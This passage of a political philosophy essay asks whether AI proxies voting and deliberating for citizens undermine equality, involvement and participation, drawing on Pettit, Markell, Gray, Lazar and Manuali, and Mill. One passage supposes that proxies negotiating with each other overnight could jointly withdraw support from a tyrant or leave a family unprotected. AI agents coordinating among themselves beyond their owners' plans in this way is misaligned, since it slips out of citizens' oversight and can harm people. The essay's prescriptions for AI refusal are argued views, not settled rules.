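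Unequal access to good delegates is a more serious threat. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions, a proxy has probability *a* of voting as its owner would. It adds a vote to her side with probability *a* and to the other side with probability 1 − *a*, so her side's average net gain is 2*a* − 1 votes. A proxy that is right 90 percent of the time gives her 0.8 of a vote, and one that is right 70 percent of the time gives her 0.4. A citizen with the first proxy therefore has twice the influence of a citizen with the second, though each casts one ballot. The models in the Brazilian trial predicted people without a college education less well, so those people would lose more influence.

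Kolodny's test for formal voting procedures would miss this. A procedure passes if each vote has the same chance of being decisive, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. He admits that this assumption is "utterly artificial and unrealistic" and that even a gerrymandered system might pass. But his broader definition refers to informed and autonomous influence, and a ballot that contradicts its owner's view doesn't give her influence of either kind.

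A citizen whose proxy works badly can still cast her own vote, but she will have to give up evenings that her neighbour keeps free. The inequality could be much larger outside voting, where a rich resident might buy an agent that finds every consultation and responds within hours. Kolodny thinks that fully equalising this informal influence may be infeasible, partly because it could require limits on free expression.

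None of this gives an AI much reason to refuse. Refusals would hurt residents who have no lawyer or assistant more than those who do. A town that cared about equal standing would do better to offer everyone the same good proxy, much as a court provides interpreters.

### Displaced but not dominated

Suppose the town does so. It registers a proxy for every resident without asking, though residents may correct, overrule or cancel their own. Because the proxies never tire, the council soon holds forty votes a day, and the proxies debate the proposals overnight. Residents set general instructions and check the record on Sundays. The proxies follow these instructions faithfully, and outsiders inspect the proxies.

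Nobody controls the residents, and they all have an equal say, but the town's affairs now carry on without them. A resident who would rather take part himself can cancel his proxy, but he will have no meeting to attend and forty questions to answer by evening.

The political theorist Patchen Markell describes this kind of loss in "The Insufficiency of Non-Domination" (2008). He argues that Pettit's ideal covers people's control over what happens but not their involvement in it. He calls the loss of involvement usurpation, which occurs when an activity that was people's own goes on without them. Whoever controls events, we can still ask "to what extent is it happening through you, through your activity".

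Sean Gray builds on Markell in "Two complaints about undemocratic exclusion", a chapter in a collection he edited with Fung. Gray imagines a technocrat who follows every rule and serves her constituents' interests impeccably. They would probably defer to her if she asked, but she doesn't ask. Gray thinks she wrongs them by replacing their judgement with hers on a matter that was theirs to decide. Collective decisions also create duties that people can't shirk, so the technocrat commits her constituents to things they had no part in deciding.

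Pettit might answer that the technocrat dominates her constituents unless they can remove her. This answer does not apply to the town of proxies, because the residents can overrule or cancel any proxy.

Markell and Gray can defend involvement without claiming that it makes people's lives better. A father might choose his daughter's husband without consulting her and happen to pick the man she would have picked. She could object that the choice was hers without believing that courtship enriches anybody's life. If she had asked her father to choose, she would have missed the same experience but had no complaint. Her consent makes the difference because her complaint is about a right, whereas a perfectionist would say that she missed something good in both cases.

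Participation can therefore matter because it belongs to people and others may not take it from them. This ground is neither instrumental nor perfectionist, but it gives an AI no reason to refuse the nurse. By Gray's definition, usurpation occurs only when somebody displaces people's judgement without their consent, and the nurse asks for her proxy.

But her consent has limits. A woman who agreed to let an AI vote for her in sewer-board elections has hardly agreed to let it vote five years later on selling the hospital. An AI that respected her right would tell her about unusual questions and ask her to renew her consent from time to time.

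She also cannot consent for the man who wants a meeting. If most residents delegate, the hearings may lose their audience and the council may speed up until no human can follow. Each resident gives up only her own role, but together they leave him with nowhere to participate. The town could protect him by limiting the number of votes and keeping hearings that people attend. That would do more for him than a chatbot that turned his neighbours away.

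### Is taking part a piece of freedom?

Pettit can also give participation more than an instrumental role. He compares protective laws to antibodies: having antibodies is part of being immune and doesn't merely cause it. The comparison seems to fit popular control too. If citizens' control over the state is part of their freedom, and that control consists partly of things they do, then some participation is part of freedom.

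How much participation this takes depends on how a people exercises control, since no citizen exercises it alone. In the 2026 draft, Pettit describes the people as a team with plans already in place, like lifeguards who know what to do if a current carries a swimmer out or a swimmer gets cramp. Each member plays a part, expecting the others to play theirs. Some citizens vote, sue or protest, and others merely accept that their neighbours may do so. If nobody were prepared to do any of this, the people would have no control, even though the constitution would still exist on paper.

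This brings Pettit closer to Sandel on communities. Both can say that a town whose residents play no part in its government is unfree, and that this is part of what being unfree means. They still disagree about individuals, because on Pettit's view the nurse can play a part just by not obstructing others. Pettit also doesn't have to value participation apart from the freedom it is part of. Somebody has to watch the water for a beach to be guarded, but nobody has to find the watching fulfilling. He comes no closer to Arendt, who thought people had to give up the wish for control to be free.

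Pettit's account of the people as a team raises a further problem for mass delegation. Kolodny objects that a people able to check the state could harm individuals by lifting the check. Pettit answers that citizens have no joint plan for lifting it. He makes the same point against the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie, who thought that a despot's subjects could bring him down by ceasing to obey. Pettit argues that they can't simply stop, because they have no plan that would let each expect the others to stop too.

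Proxies that negotiated with each other could produce such plans. They might agree overnight to withdraw their support from a tyrant, or to leave an unpopular family without protection. Pettit's answer would then fail even if every proxy obeyed its owner and no company controlled more than a few of them. Designers could reduce the danger by letting proxies vote but not bargain, but this would also remove much of the debate that Schneier and Sanders hope for.

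### Reasons that only a participant can act on

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, use several of these grounds to argue that AI should be kept out of formal democratic decisions. They value democracy for its own sake because it affirms citizens' equality, lets them authorise and check those who act for them, and gives them a chance to exercise civic virtue. They also value its effects, since it helps losers accept defeat, changes people's preferences through contact with others, and draws on what many people know.

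They accept that AI agents might eventually represent voters more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they still conclude that AI representatives seem a bad idea "on first principles".

One of their reasons is that nobody can develop civic virtue by delegating politics. This is a civic humanist reason, since they describe active participation as part of a good life. They also doubt that AI agents would think as differently from one another as their owners do. This worry is instrumental, and the near-identical opinions on Habermolt support it.

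Lazar and Manuali also argue that the losers would have little reason to accept a result produced by AI agents. This is a good objection to a language model that writes a group's decision in a way nobody can reproduce or inspect. It is weaker against PROXY, where an AI votes for its owner on all local ballots, because the town could still count those votes by ordinary majority rule. Nobody can see exactly how a proxy chose, but that is also true of a human voter. Losers would have a better complaint if their own proxies had misread them, because they could not then regard the result as tough luck.

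Their most distinctive claim is that people have "participatory reasons" to engage with one another themselves. In their view, it is valuable in its own right to meet opponents, see the question from their side and change your mind as a result. If this is valuable because it improves the person who does it, the reason is perfectionist again, but people may also owe it to each other.

Suppose a councillor must vote on a road that would destroy a family's house. The family can reasonably ask him to hear them first. He can't do that by having an AI read their letter, just as he couldn't apologise to a friend by sending an assistant. He would be listening for the family's sake. But they could sensibly prefer keeping their house to being heard, so this reason for listening has to be weighed against the quality of the decision.

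### What a citizen can give away

Involvement is the strongest of these grounds, because it still explains what is wrong in a town where everyone has an equal and well-controlled proxy. In PROXY, it supports helping a citizen who asks for herself and refusing some people who ask for someone else. Suppose the manager of a care home wants an AI to set up proxies for forty residents, using what the staff know about their opinions. The proxies might vote exactly as the residents would, but the residents haven't agreed to delegate their votes. The AI should decline and offer to help the staff explain the ballot to each resident who wants to vote.

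John Stuart Mill would have objected that even the nurse can't give her vote away so freely. He thought a vote is power over other people, so a voter has no more right than a juror to follow her private wishes. That would make PROXY much more like OFFICE, where a juror or councillor lets an AI decide the matter before them. But many countries let a voter stay at home or choose a candidate for a trivial reason, and no court knowingly lets a juror decide that way. A community that gives voters this freedom largely treats the vote as the voter's to use or not, though its election law may still forbid her to hand it over.

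In OFFICE, a juror who lets an AI decide for her can consent only for herself. The community gave the verdict to a group of citizens, and neither the community nor the other jurors have agreed to let an AI take over part of the community's activity. The defendant also loses one of the people who owed him a hearing.

Equal standing adds little here, because on Kolodny's view a machine can't be the defendant's superior. A defendant who thinks the jurors look down on him might prefer the machine. His preference deserves some weight, but a juror can't decide alone to act on it. If a legislature openly created an AI tribunal and let defendants choose it, nobody would usurp the community's role. A defendant who chose it would also give up his claim to have jurors hear him, as defendants in many American courts already do when they ask a judge to decide alone.
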